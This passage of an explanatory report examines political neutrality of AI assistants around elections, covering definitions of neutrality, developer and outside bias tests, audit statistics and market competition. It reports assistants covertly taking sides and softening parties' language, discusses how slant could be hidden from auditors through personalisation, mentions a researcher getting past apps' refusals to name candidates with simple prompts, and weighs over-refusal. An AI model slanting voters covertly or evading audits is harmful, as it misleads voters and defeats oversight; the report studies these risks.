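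| Balance between parties | Equal space and courtesy for each party | Each party's position, at equal length |
| Agreement with evidence | Claims as strong as the research supports | Impersonation is rare, and the law would probably change turnout little |
| Perceived fairness | Approval from supporters and opponents | Whatever wording both groups rate as fair |

These answers can contradict one another. If one party claimed that voter impersonation was common, the assistant could give the claim equal space or say that it was wrong, but if it said the claim was wrong, it would no longer be treating the parties equally.

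Neutrality of effect is the least attractive of the six. Stray, Yang and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that an assistant that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. Rawls thought this kind of neutrality was impossible. According to Dai and Xiao's *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he also held that no institution could satisfy all three of his versions of neutrality.

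Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. One answer can then be more neutral than another without either being perfectly neutral, but the comparison requires a standard. The evidence-based answer about the ID law is more neutral than a party leaflet by most of these standards, but supporters and opponents might both dislike it because each side loses one of its favourite arguments.

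### Whether neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality is out of reach in theory and in practice. (Jillian Fisher also led the experiment in which participants divided a city budget.) Their theoretical argument has four parts:

- Neutrality itself promotes certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
- No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are a position too.
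- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

They add that, in practice, the training text and the people who rate answers introduce their own biases. Models' answers also vary somewhat at random, so even a model that was neutral on average could give a particular user a biased answer.

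The first part is less damaging than it looks. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten argues that one can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. For example, the United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Patten thinks states should usually be neutral between ways of life because people deserve a fair opportunity to pursue their own. A developer could keep its assistant neutral on the ID law because it wants voters to decide for themselves. That would give it no reason to be neutral toward someone who wanted to stop their opponents from voting.

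An assistant can describe several positions without recommending the one in the middle. Neutrality is hard to confirm, which is a reason to distrust promises of it but doesn't prove that every assistant is biased. Random errors that favour neither side mostly cancel out over an election, though they may still mislead individual voters.

The more serious point is that doing nothing can favor one side. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) retells an example that Raz used, in which two children ask their father to step into a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out or helps both equally. Raz would call the father neutral, but concluded that neutrality can be unfair.

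Raz also argued that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Iwasa therefore reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, while Fisher and colleagues quote Raz in support of approximating it. The two readings are easier to reconcile for an assistant than for a state, because a developer can publish a baseline and let others measure departures from it, though others can still dispute the baseline itself.

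Iwasa adds a small mathematical argument. If one person wants −4 units and another wants 6, supplying 1 unit is equally far from both. If a third person wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could make the distances nearly equal by supplying 1,000 units, since they would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, but that would be useless to everyone. Similarly, an assistant that answers every political question with something hopelessly vague is close to neutral but useless.

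If neutrality of aim is attainable, the impossibility of neutral effects probably doesn't matter for judging a developer's honesty. But developer influence includes unintended effects, and a developer with honest aims can still have a great deal of influence. Patten gives the example of a government that makes the majority's religion official only because this will strengthen the state's authority. The government doesn't aim to promote the religion, but most people would still call the policy non-neutral. Similarly, a developer that licensed articles from a single conservative newspaper group because they were cheap would not be aiming to promote conservative views.

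Patten therefore proposes a third option, neutrality of treatment, which requires a policy to help or hinder rival views equally. For an assistant, this would mean working as hard on the case for the ID law as on the case against it. This seems a better target than neutrality of aim or effect, because outsiders can compare the two answers without knowing the developer's motives or predicting votes. The effects could still be unequal, since one side may have better arguments, but Stray and colleagues think the better arguments should persuade people in that case.

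### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues reject full neutrality and propose eight ways to approximate it. They rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it leaves the user. The table applies each approach to the ID law and lists the qualities on which it falls short in their ratings.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
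| Single answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Usefulness, control |
| Single answer | Avoidance | It lists the accepted forms of ID but doesn't discuss fairness | Clarity, control |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Single answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
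| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | It answers consistently, whoever asks | Control |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics | Safety, fairness |
| Whole system | System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's known biases | Safety, fairness |
| Whole market | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among assistants with different biases | Safety, clarity |

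Uniform neutrality requires the smallest trade-offs in these ratings, but Fisher and colleagues accept that a uniform system can still give biased answers. An assistant that told every voter the ID law was unfair, for example, would be consistent but biased. Reflective neutrality avoids imposing one view on everybody, but it reinforces what each user already believes. The two conflict because an assistant can't both ignore a user's politics and mirror them.

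The researchers then tested which approximations models used for single answers. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 several kinds of question, including 44 about voting procedures, 48 about universal human rights and 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions. They decided in advance which kind of response was best for each.

GPT-4o came closest to giving the responses the researchers wanted. It answered 88.6 percent of the voting questions directly and presented several views in response to 99.3 percent of the opinion prompts. Claude was the most cautious. The researchers wanted plain answers to the human rights questions, but Claude gave several views on 68.8 percent of them and avoided another 16.7 percent. On political opinions, Llama took a side without saying so in 8.1 percent of its answers, and R1 did so in 20.8 percent.

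GPT-4o classified all these answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers only 75 percent of the time on a small sample. The categories are also crude, since an answer counts as pluralist if it presents several views, even if it presents one much better. In a separate study that year, Americans rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted of any company's. The studies' questions and models were not identical, but the results are compatible because a model can list both sides and still favour one.

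Newer models have replaced all four, and more recent tests examine the content of answers more closely. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. On the German material, the models averaged 98 percent for impartiality. Their recurring weakness was softening the parties' language, which the researchers count as a failure of impartiality. If a party attacks the ID law as "racist voter suppression" and an assistant reports "concerns about access", the answer sounds neutral but misleads voters about the party.

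### Refusal

A developer that makes its assistant refuse to recommend candidates gives up its most direct means of steering voters who defer to the assistant. Users also easily understand a refusal, but they may not notice a slanted comparison of candidates.

The harm from a refusal depends on how much the assistant refuses to discuss. Claude at first gave Mia Taylor no recommendation, but it did describe the candidates. If an assistant won't discuss the candidates at all, voters may fall back on the name they recognize, which often belongs to the incumbent. Suppose 10,000 people ask about two candidates for judge and would split evenly after reading a fair comparison. If the assistant refuses and 60 percent choose the familiar name, the refusal has moved 1,000 votes and given that candidate a lead of 2,000.

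Raz's point about baselines applies here. The refusal helped the better-known candidate compared with an assistant that answers, but it may have changed nothing compared with a world without assistants. The second comparison becomes less convincing as voters come to rely on AI, because someone who expected an assistant's help the night before an election may not have time to look elsewhere.

Refusal probably hurts the least informed voters the most. In the German audit, people with little interest in politics gained the most from Gemini's recommendations. An assistant that refuses could refer them to a voting advice application, but Atkinson and Saproza note that these sites mainly attract young, highly educated people who already follow politics. Other voters may turn to campaign advertising or a partisan friend.

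A recommendation doesn't necessarily help lesser-known candidates either. Gemini hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, another small German party, so a refusal might have helped those parties more than its advice did. A neutral comparison of every candidate seems better than a refusal or a recommendation, if the assistant has enough information to write one.

Refusals can also be selective. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model that refuses one side's questions more often is biased as a system, even if each refusal is harmless on its own. This is a practical concern, since GPT-5 Mini's refusals in Japan were somewhat more common for right-leaning voters.

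### False balance

Giving both sides equal time can mislead voters when the evidence isn't equal. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Gemini called both bad and left it to the individual to decide. Google quickly fixed this answer, but assistants still have to decide when a question has two sides.

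Broadcasters faced a similar problem from 1949 to 1987, when the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics argued that many stations avoided controversy instead, because they didn't want to give airtime to everyone who might demand it. Requiring balance can therefore lead to silence, just as a rule against answering would.

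The ID law is easier to handle if the assistant separates questions of evidence from questions of values. It should report what is known, and how certain that is, about how often impersonation happens and how much the law would reduce turnout. Whether preventing a few cases of fraud justifies making some people obtain an ID is a question of values, where giving opposing views equal treatment makes more sense.

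Stray and colleagues doubt that the division is always so clear, because people also disagree about which sources and methods to trust. They expect users to reject misleading arguments, so answers that both sides approve of should tend to be factual. This is plausible, but they tested only questions about values and leave testing this prediction to future work.

Current models also have trouble expressing the right degree of certainty. The models that Peters and colleagues tested averaged 97 percent on a combined measure of faithfulness, impartiality and calibrated certainty when the evidence was clear, but 80 percent when it was contradictory. Campaigns produce plenty of contradictory evidence, so voters are likely to meet this problem often.

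A complaint about false balance can be partisan, though. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Many people disagree about vouchers, mostly over values.

An assistant must also decide whose views count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing positions in proportion to public support. If an answer has room for four positions, any group that broadly agrees and makes up at least a quarter of the population would be guaranteed representation. No party won a quarter of the vote in the 2025 Dutch election, so this rule would not guarantee representation to any single party's voters.

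### Slant as users see it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the neutrality of AI models rather than defining neutrality themselves. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people rate the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats did in those from seven.

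OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which people rated about neutral on average. In a second round in late summer 2025, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning, although xAI had been pushing Grok's answers on X to the right. The researchers may have tested a version without the instructions that xAI used on X.

People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This could explain why Republicans saw more left-wing slant in the models than Democrats did. But Democrats saw some too, which the effect can't easily explain, so the models probably leaned left in a way that both parties recognized.

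Telling a model to be neutral reduced its perceived slant and made users trust it more. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted. Developers that want to be neutral may therefore not have to choose between balance and popularity.

Stray and colleagues turned perception into a formal definition. They look for answers that can't gain approval on one side of an issue without losing it on the other, and choose the one on which the two sides' approval is most equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

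| Answer | Approval, more conservative side | Approval, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

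Grok's default answers were almost perfectly balanced, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer won more approval from one side without losing any from the other. The two-paragraph answer was both balanced and well liked. Its approval was less than 10 percent below that of an answer that took the reader's own side. The gap was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower, apparently because they objected to hearing the other side at all.

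Several people reject perceived slant as a sufficient standard, including Hall, who helped measure it. Hall points out that a false answer can seem neutral, a true one can seem biased, and a cautious one can favour the status quo. Developers may prefer to be judged by their aims. After OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers told Fox Business that they were measuring users' perceptions, not the companies' motives (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). Anthropic's stated aim, quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), is for people across the political spectrum to see Claude "rightly" as fair, which requires the perception to be correct as well as favourable.

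Critics of formal equality also object that treating a powerful group and an oppressed one alike preserves the oppression. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives a small minority as much weight as a large majority, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. But the weaker side isn't always the smaller one, so the first reply doesn't always work.

The main weakness of perceived slant as a measure of neutrality in voting advice is that people can't object to an omission they don't notice. Most Americans know enough about abortion or gun control to recognize a missing argument. But if an assistant leaves out the best reason to elect one of two candidates for the water board, supporters of both may rate its answer as fair.

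## How do developers test for neutrality, and could outsiders detect a breach?

Developers mostly test an assistant's neutrality by asking it political questions and having another AI model grade the answers. Outsiders run their own tests, which would probably catch a large change in the advice everybody gets but could easily miss a small change or one that affected only certain users.

### Company rules in 2026

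*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' election rules in June. The table also draws on Anthropic's April statement and on OpenAI's statement, which the company updated on 20 October.

| Company | Recommending candidates | Disputed issues | Election sources | Political advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No explicit ban in its election statement, but ChatGPT usually declines | "Objective by default", with the user in control | Democracy Works for voting rules, the Associated Press for results | Banned |
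| Anthropic | No explicit ban in its election statement, but the system prompt lets Claude decline | Equal depth and rigour for opposing views | Web search, and a banner that links to Democracy Works' TurboVote | Not covered in its election statement |
| Google | Not covered | Not covered | Links to official resources | Rules against deceptive ads |
| xAI | No clear rule | No clear rule | No clear rule | No clear rule |
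| Meta | No rule for Meta AI | No rule for Meta AI | No rule for Meta AI | Labels on AI-generated ads |

Some of these rules depend on which product a voter uses. When Bernard tried Google's products, ordinary search gave no AI answers to election questions, but Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode did. OpenAI's written rules for campaigns are inconsistent, because its formal policy forbids any use for political campaigning while its election statement lets campaigns use ChatGPT for planning, briefings and everyday writing.

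Outsiders can detect a breach only if the company has a rule to break. According to the San Francisco Standard, which Bernard cites, Grok readily endorsed candidates in the first half of the year. In October, the Grok app declined to do so. Because xAI has no clear election policy, it is hard to know whether the company changed its mind or the testers phrased their questions differently.

Even the written promises are too general to settle many cases. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT won't conceal relevant facts to nudge users in a particular direction. If ChatGPT compared the invented candidates Alvarez and Brandt on housing and left out the rent cap, it might have broken that promise or just given a short answer.

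### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests whether a model helps both political sides equally well. The test has four steps:

1. Write two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.
2. Give the model each request separately and collect one answer to each.
3. Have a second AI model compare the two answers. A pair fails on even-handedness if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points. The grader also records whether each answer mentions opposing views and whether the model refused.
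4. Repeat this for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and average the results, counting every pair equally.

| Model | Published | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
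| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt | September 2026 | 98.3% |

Anthropic tested its own models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which makes the comparison between companies slightly uneven. It has also found that a system prompt can appreciably change the score.

A Claude model graded the answers in November, which could have biased the results, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade some of them. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar test. But two models trained on much of the same text could agree because they both miss the same slant.

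Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only called the issue complex and didn't do what the user had asked, whereas Claude marked such pairs as failures. This disagreement mattered most for Llama 4, so its score of 66 percent partly reflects how strictly the grader treated vague answers.

A high average can also hide a serious problem on a few topics. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each topic has nine pairs on average, so a model could fail every pair on seven topics and still score 95 percent. The score also doesn't show which side got the worse answers, so it would be the same whether the failures hurt both parties equally or all hurt one.

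The latest improvement came from requests that have little to do with choosing a candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, because it was more even-handed when asked for funny stories that argue a political position and when asked to convince the user of a view. It also refused less often (2.1 percent of the time, down from 5.1 percent). This is progress on what the test measures, but comparing two judges fairly for a voter is a different task.

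Anthropic has a separate election test for misuse by users. It contains 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. In April, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. A model could get the same score while favouring one party in every answer about candidates.

### OpenAI's definition of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five kinds of behaviour as political bias:

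- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting others, when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions it had written, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. Among the older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

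Both companies count refusals against a model. Bernard doubts that a refusal is a sign of bias, and suggests that the idea comes partly from conservative complaints about censorship. This objection seems right if a model refuses both sides equally often, but not if it refuses one side more, which Anthropic's pairs can reveal.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. This offers only limited reassurance, because nearly all of those responses are about something other than politics. In Anthropic's usage data, requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent of conversations. If ChatGPT's users are similar, nearly every answer to such a request could be slanted without pushing the total much above OpenAI's figure. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly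 to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, on the grounds that separate systems choose the sources. That is a large omission for elections, since assistants often have to look up current candidates. A developer could pass this test and still influence voters through the websites its assistant reads.

### How outsiders reached such different results

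The harshest outside result came from Forum AI, which reported in May 2026 that 90 percent of AI answers about the midterms were flawed in accuracy, slant or sourcing. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy and other subjects. Former officials, economists, journalists and others from both parties defined what counted as a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with these experts 86 percent of the time.

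The 90 percent failure rate is a poor guide to how slanted the assistants are, because an answer failed if it had any one of these flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error, which leaves about 54 percent that failed only on slant or sourcing. Across all subjects, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15 percent cited a foreign state-controlled news outlet, so at most 40 percent had either flaw. Either the election answers were much worse than the rest, or the judges also failed answers for other weak sources, such as the shops, consultancies and other commercial sites that appeared in over 45 percent of answers.

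Forum AI's results on the direction of slant are more useful. All of Claude's slanted election answers leaned left, as did 92 percent of ChatGPT's and 90 percent of Gemini's, while 76 percent of Grok's leaned right. These are percentages of slanted answers only, so an assistant that gave very few slanted answers could still have a lopsided figure.

States United, which studies how elections are run, found much better accuracy. Its *AI and Elections* reports no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI in January and February 2026, compared with error rates of 8.2 and 6.9 percent a few months earlier. Most of the questions were practical, such as how to register to vote in Arizona, Michigan or Pennsylvania.

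An answer could be accurate and still leave out information voters need. ChatGPT omitted declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor, and only 39.4 percent of all its answers mentioned the state's election website. By States United's standard, an answer that names four of nine candidates contains no error, but the other five could lose some votes as a result.

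Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report on a later test of seven chatbots on voting logistics. The chatbots gave outdated or inaccurate answers 13.9 percent of the time in October. Claude was wrong on about one question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Claude's poor result is consistent with Forum AI's test, where 41 percent of Claude's answers contained an error, compared with 9 percent of ChatGPT's.

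All of these figures can be correct, because the tests count different things:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Grader | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Unequal help for opposing requests | AI model | 4 to 5% of pairs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Any sign of the five kinds of bias | AI model | Under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | A factual error, a slant or a bad source | AI judges matched to experts | 90% of election answers |
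| States United, early 2026 | A false claim | Researchers | 0% |

Question format also matters. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that many chatbots scored over 90 percent on multiple-choice questions about the day's news. Picking one of a few options is easier than writing several paragraphs without a mistake.

The same behaviour can pass one test and fail another. Forum AI gave the assistants two statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever it was given, and Forum AI failed both answers. Anthropic's test would rate the pair as even-handed, though, if ChatGPT argued equally well for both sides. Grok took the right-wing position both times, which both tests should catch. Claude and Gemini passed by engaging with each claim without endorsing it.

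Grok's results conflict the most. It scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, while the survey described in *AI's Political Architecture* found that Americans perceived it as the most left-wing model, and Forum AI found that it leaned right. xAI has often changed Grok, so differences between versions explain some of the conflict. But a single version could in principle produce all three results if it helped both sides on request, sounded liberal on moral questions and relied on conservative sources for election news.

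### What an audit can detect

Suppose an auditor keeps asking an assistant to choose between two candidates, and it names Brandt 50 percent of the time. The developer then changes something, and the true rate rises to 53 percent. The auditor needs enough answers to tell this apart from chance. The usual formula for the number of answers before the change, with the same number again afterwards, is

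*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (80 percent power). For a rise from 50 to 53 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4991 / 0.0009, or about 4,350 answers.

| Brandt's share rises from 50% to | Answers needed before, and again after |
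|---|---|
| 51% | 39,200 |
| 53% | 4,350 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 385 |

At today's level of use, it would matter little if an auditor missed a three-point change. Under the earlier assumptions that 15 percent of voters consult the assistant and 10 percent of those follow it, the change would move at most 0.045 percent of votes. If a fifth of all voters followed the assistant, the same change could move up to 0.6 percent of votes and shift the margin by up to 1.2 points, enough to decide a close race.

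Collecting four thousand answers costs little for one assistant and one race. But an auditor who watches four assistants in five races makes 20 comparisons, and has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. To bring that risk back to about 5 percent, the auditor would need roughly 8,300 answers on each side of every comparison. Watching thousands of local contests, where a slant could matter most, would cost far more.

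This method also detects only changes. An assistant that has favoured one party since its launch would show no shift, so the auditor would need another benchmark. Choosing one would involve disputes about neutrality.

Personalisation makes detection harder. Suppose a developer raised Brandt's share from 50 to 80 percent, but only for the tenth of users whose stored memories suggest they are undecided. The average across all users would rise by three points. An auditor who used fresh accounts with no memory would see no change. One who knew which users to imitate would need only about 36 answers before and 36 after to detect the shift, so this knowledge can be more valuable than a large sample.

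OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that its personalisation settings affect only how ChatGPT communicates facts. Even if that is true, the emphasis could change, and outsiders need logged-in accounts with realistic histories to check. States United tried something similar, using a Google account with a history of browsing election-sceptic sites. Google stopped writing summaries before the researchers collected any of that account's 79 responses, so they couldn't separate the effect of the account from that of the new format.

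Frequent updates cause the same problem more generally. An auditor can't go back and collect answers from before an unannounced change. If a developer updates the model, the system prompt and the search engine within a fortnight, the auditor may see that the advice changed but not know which update caused it. Cen and colleagues did not explain two of the three abrupt shifts in their 2024 data.

### What would help outsiders

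Publishing system prompts is the easiest improvement, because outsiders can read an instruction much faster than they can infer it from thousands of answers. In July 2025, for example, users blamed Grok's tilt to the right on its new instructions, according to Fortune. But a published prompt only helps if it is the one in use, and xAI's sometimes wasn't. It also doesn't show how the model was post-trained or how sources are ranked.

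Auditors could use a dated log of changes to separate answers given before a change from those given after it. The log would need to cover the model, the prompt, the search sources and the refusal rules, including changes the developer considers minor. Developers could also keep old versions available to researchers, who could then put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day. News about the candidates would be the same for both, so it couldn't explain any difference in their answers.

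Researchers need access to the product that voters use, with its memory and search switched on. Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited some useful outside scrutiny, but each company chooses who takes part. Anthropic is working with three groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a review that covers political conversations, and OpenAI has held feedback sessions with civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

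A fixed set of questions makes small changes easier to see. Suppose an assistant names Brandt 95 percent of the time on half of the questions and 5 percent of the time on the other half. An auditor who asks the same questions before and after a three-point rise on each needs about 820 answers to detect it, compared with 4,350 if the assistant named Brandt about half the time on every question. Anthropic has published its questions so that others can repeat its test. But a developer can train its model to do well on public questions, so auditors should keep some of theirs secret and replace them regularly.

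States United more modestly proposes that every election answer include a link to the state's election website. Claude's TurboVote banner already does something like this. The banner is separate from the model's text, so it still works when the model makes a mistake. It helps with deadlines and polling places, but it can't correct a slanted comparison of candidates.

### The developers' objections

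Developers complain that outside tests often don't reflect what people see. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the interface for software developers rather than ChatGPT and had demanded a recommendation.

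This objection has some force, since the consumer apps declined to answer the same question. But Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, later got around those refusals with simple prompts, and that the apps' choices largely matched the earlier ones. Parikh also expects the same leanings to affect less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. If so, an app that refuses to name a candidate would still lean towards one side in other answers. The companies are also partly responsible for the objection, because researchers would have less reason to use the developer interface if they had proper access to the consumer products.

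Outsiders can measure changes in an assistant's recommendations without an agreed definition of political bias. Anthropic accepts that there is no consensus on the definition and that other measures might give quite different results. But an auditor can report that recommendations moved eight points toward one party on a given day, and leave others to argue about which position was neutral.

Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by one of Forum AI's experts, defends the companies on different grounds. It says they must balance the paternalism of refusing too much against the risk of influencing elections by answering everything. They also have to decide how much weight to give the latest news and how to guess what a user wants. These difficulties are good reasons to forgive an imperfect answer, but they also show how many political choices a company makes when it designs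 an assistant, which is a reason to record those choices publicly.

Companies could reasonably argue that full disclosure carries risks. Conversation logs contain private political opinions, and a detailed account of how an assistant ranks its sources would help campaigns and foreign propagandists manipulate it. Neither risk justifies keeping the dates of updates secret. For the more sensitive material, a company could let vetted researchers run their own questions on its systems and publish only the totals, so that neither users' conversations nor the ranking formula would have to leave the company.

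## Does competition among AI providers limit their political influence?

Competition probably limits what one provider can do alone, but it does much less to limit a slant that rival assistants share. The case for relying on competition is that users who notice a bias can switch to another assistant, which gives every provider a reason to be fair. If some slants survive, those that favour the left and the right partly cancel out in the total vote.

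This argument needs four things to be true:

- Several providers have enough users to matter.
- Users can see the bias.
- Switching is easy.
- The assistants don't all make the same mistakes.

Suppose one voter in five defers to an AI assistant, and slanted advice changes the votes of a tenth of them. If every assistant leans the same way, 2 percent of all votes (0.20 × 0.10) shift in that direction, however many providers there are. If three providers serve 60, 25 and 15 percent of the deferring voters, and the two smaller ones lean against the largest, the net shift is only 0.4 percent of all votes.

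| Which way the assistants lean | Net votes moved, shares of 60, 25 and 15% | Net votes moved, three equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| All the same way | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Two against one (the largest, if shares are unequal) | 0.4% | 0.67% |
| Only one leans (the largest, if shares are unequal) | 1.2% | 0.67% |

Equal shares don't always produce a smaller shift, as the middle row shows. Their advantage is that no company can do as much alone.

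Slants also cancel only partly when there are few providers. If three equal providers each lean left or right at random, the average size of the net shift is still 1 percent of votes. With nine, it is 0.55 percent.

### Who has the users

The real market resembles the unequal example. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of visits to seven large chatbot websites. The table's last column shows another firm's estimates of each assistant's share of users, from TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) and Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*.

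| Assistant | Web visits, world, October 2026 | Web visits, US, October 2026 | Users, world, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 62.9% | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 24.7% | 16.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude | 11.7% | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.5% | 1.0% | under 5% |
| Grok | 1.9% | 2.6% | under 5% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 1.1% | under 5% |
| Copilot | 0.7% | 1.1% | – |

Other measures make the market look more concentrated. ChatGPT accounted for 77 percent of the visits that chatbots sent to other websites in April, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026). Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek took nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps early in the year. Shares also vary between countries, which matters because elections are national or local. In September, ChatGPT had 68 percent of chatbot web visits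 in the United Kingdom, but Gemini narrowly led in Italy.

Website visits understate the reach of companies that build assistants into other products. They exclude much of Gemini's use on Android phones, most of Copilot's use in Windows, and Meta AI entirely. They also exclude the AI summaries above search results, so Google may reach as many voters as OpenAI.

The use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is hard to measure for a similar reason. DeepSeek publishes such models, and another company can put one in its own product without generating any visits to DeepSeek's website. That company can also retrain its copy, which shifts some of the influence over voters from the developer to the company.

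### Whether users leave

Users switch assistants. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 76.5 percent in February 2025 to 53.7 percent in May 2026, and Claude's rose from 1.4 percent to 11.7 percent by October. Some people left ChatGPT for political reasons. After OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in early 2026, more people uninstalled ChatGPT, and organizers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed millions of participants, according to Ubergizmo (2026). Claude's web visits more than doubled between February and March.

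But these users were reacting to a contract they had read about in the news, not to slanted answers. The boycott also didn't visibly shrink ChatGPT, whose web visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion a month from July 2025 to October 2026. ChatGPT lost share mainly because its rivals grew.

Grok is a closer test, because xAI openly changed Grok's political answers in July 2025. Grok's share of web visits fell only slightly, from 2.6 percent that May to 2.4 percent in October. This is weak evidence, because the figures probably miss people who use Grok inside X, and xAI released a new model the same month it changed the answers. The change in answers may also have attracted some users while driving others away.

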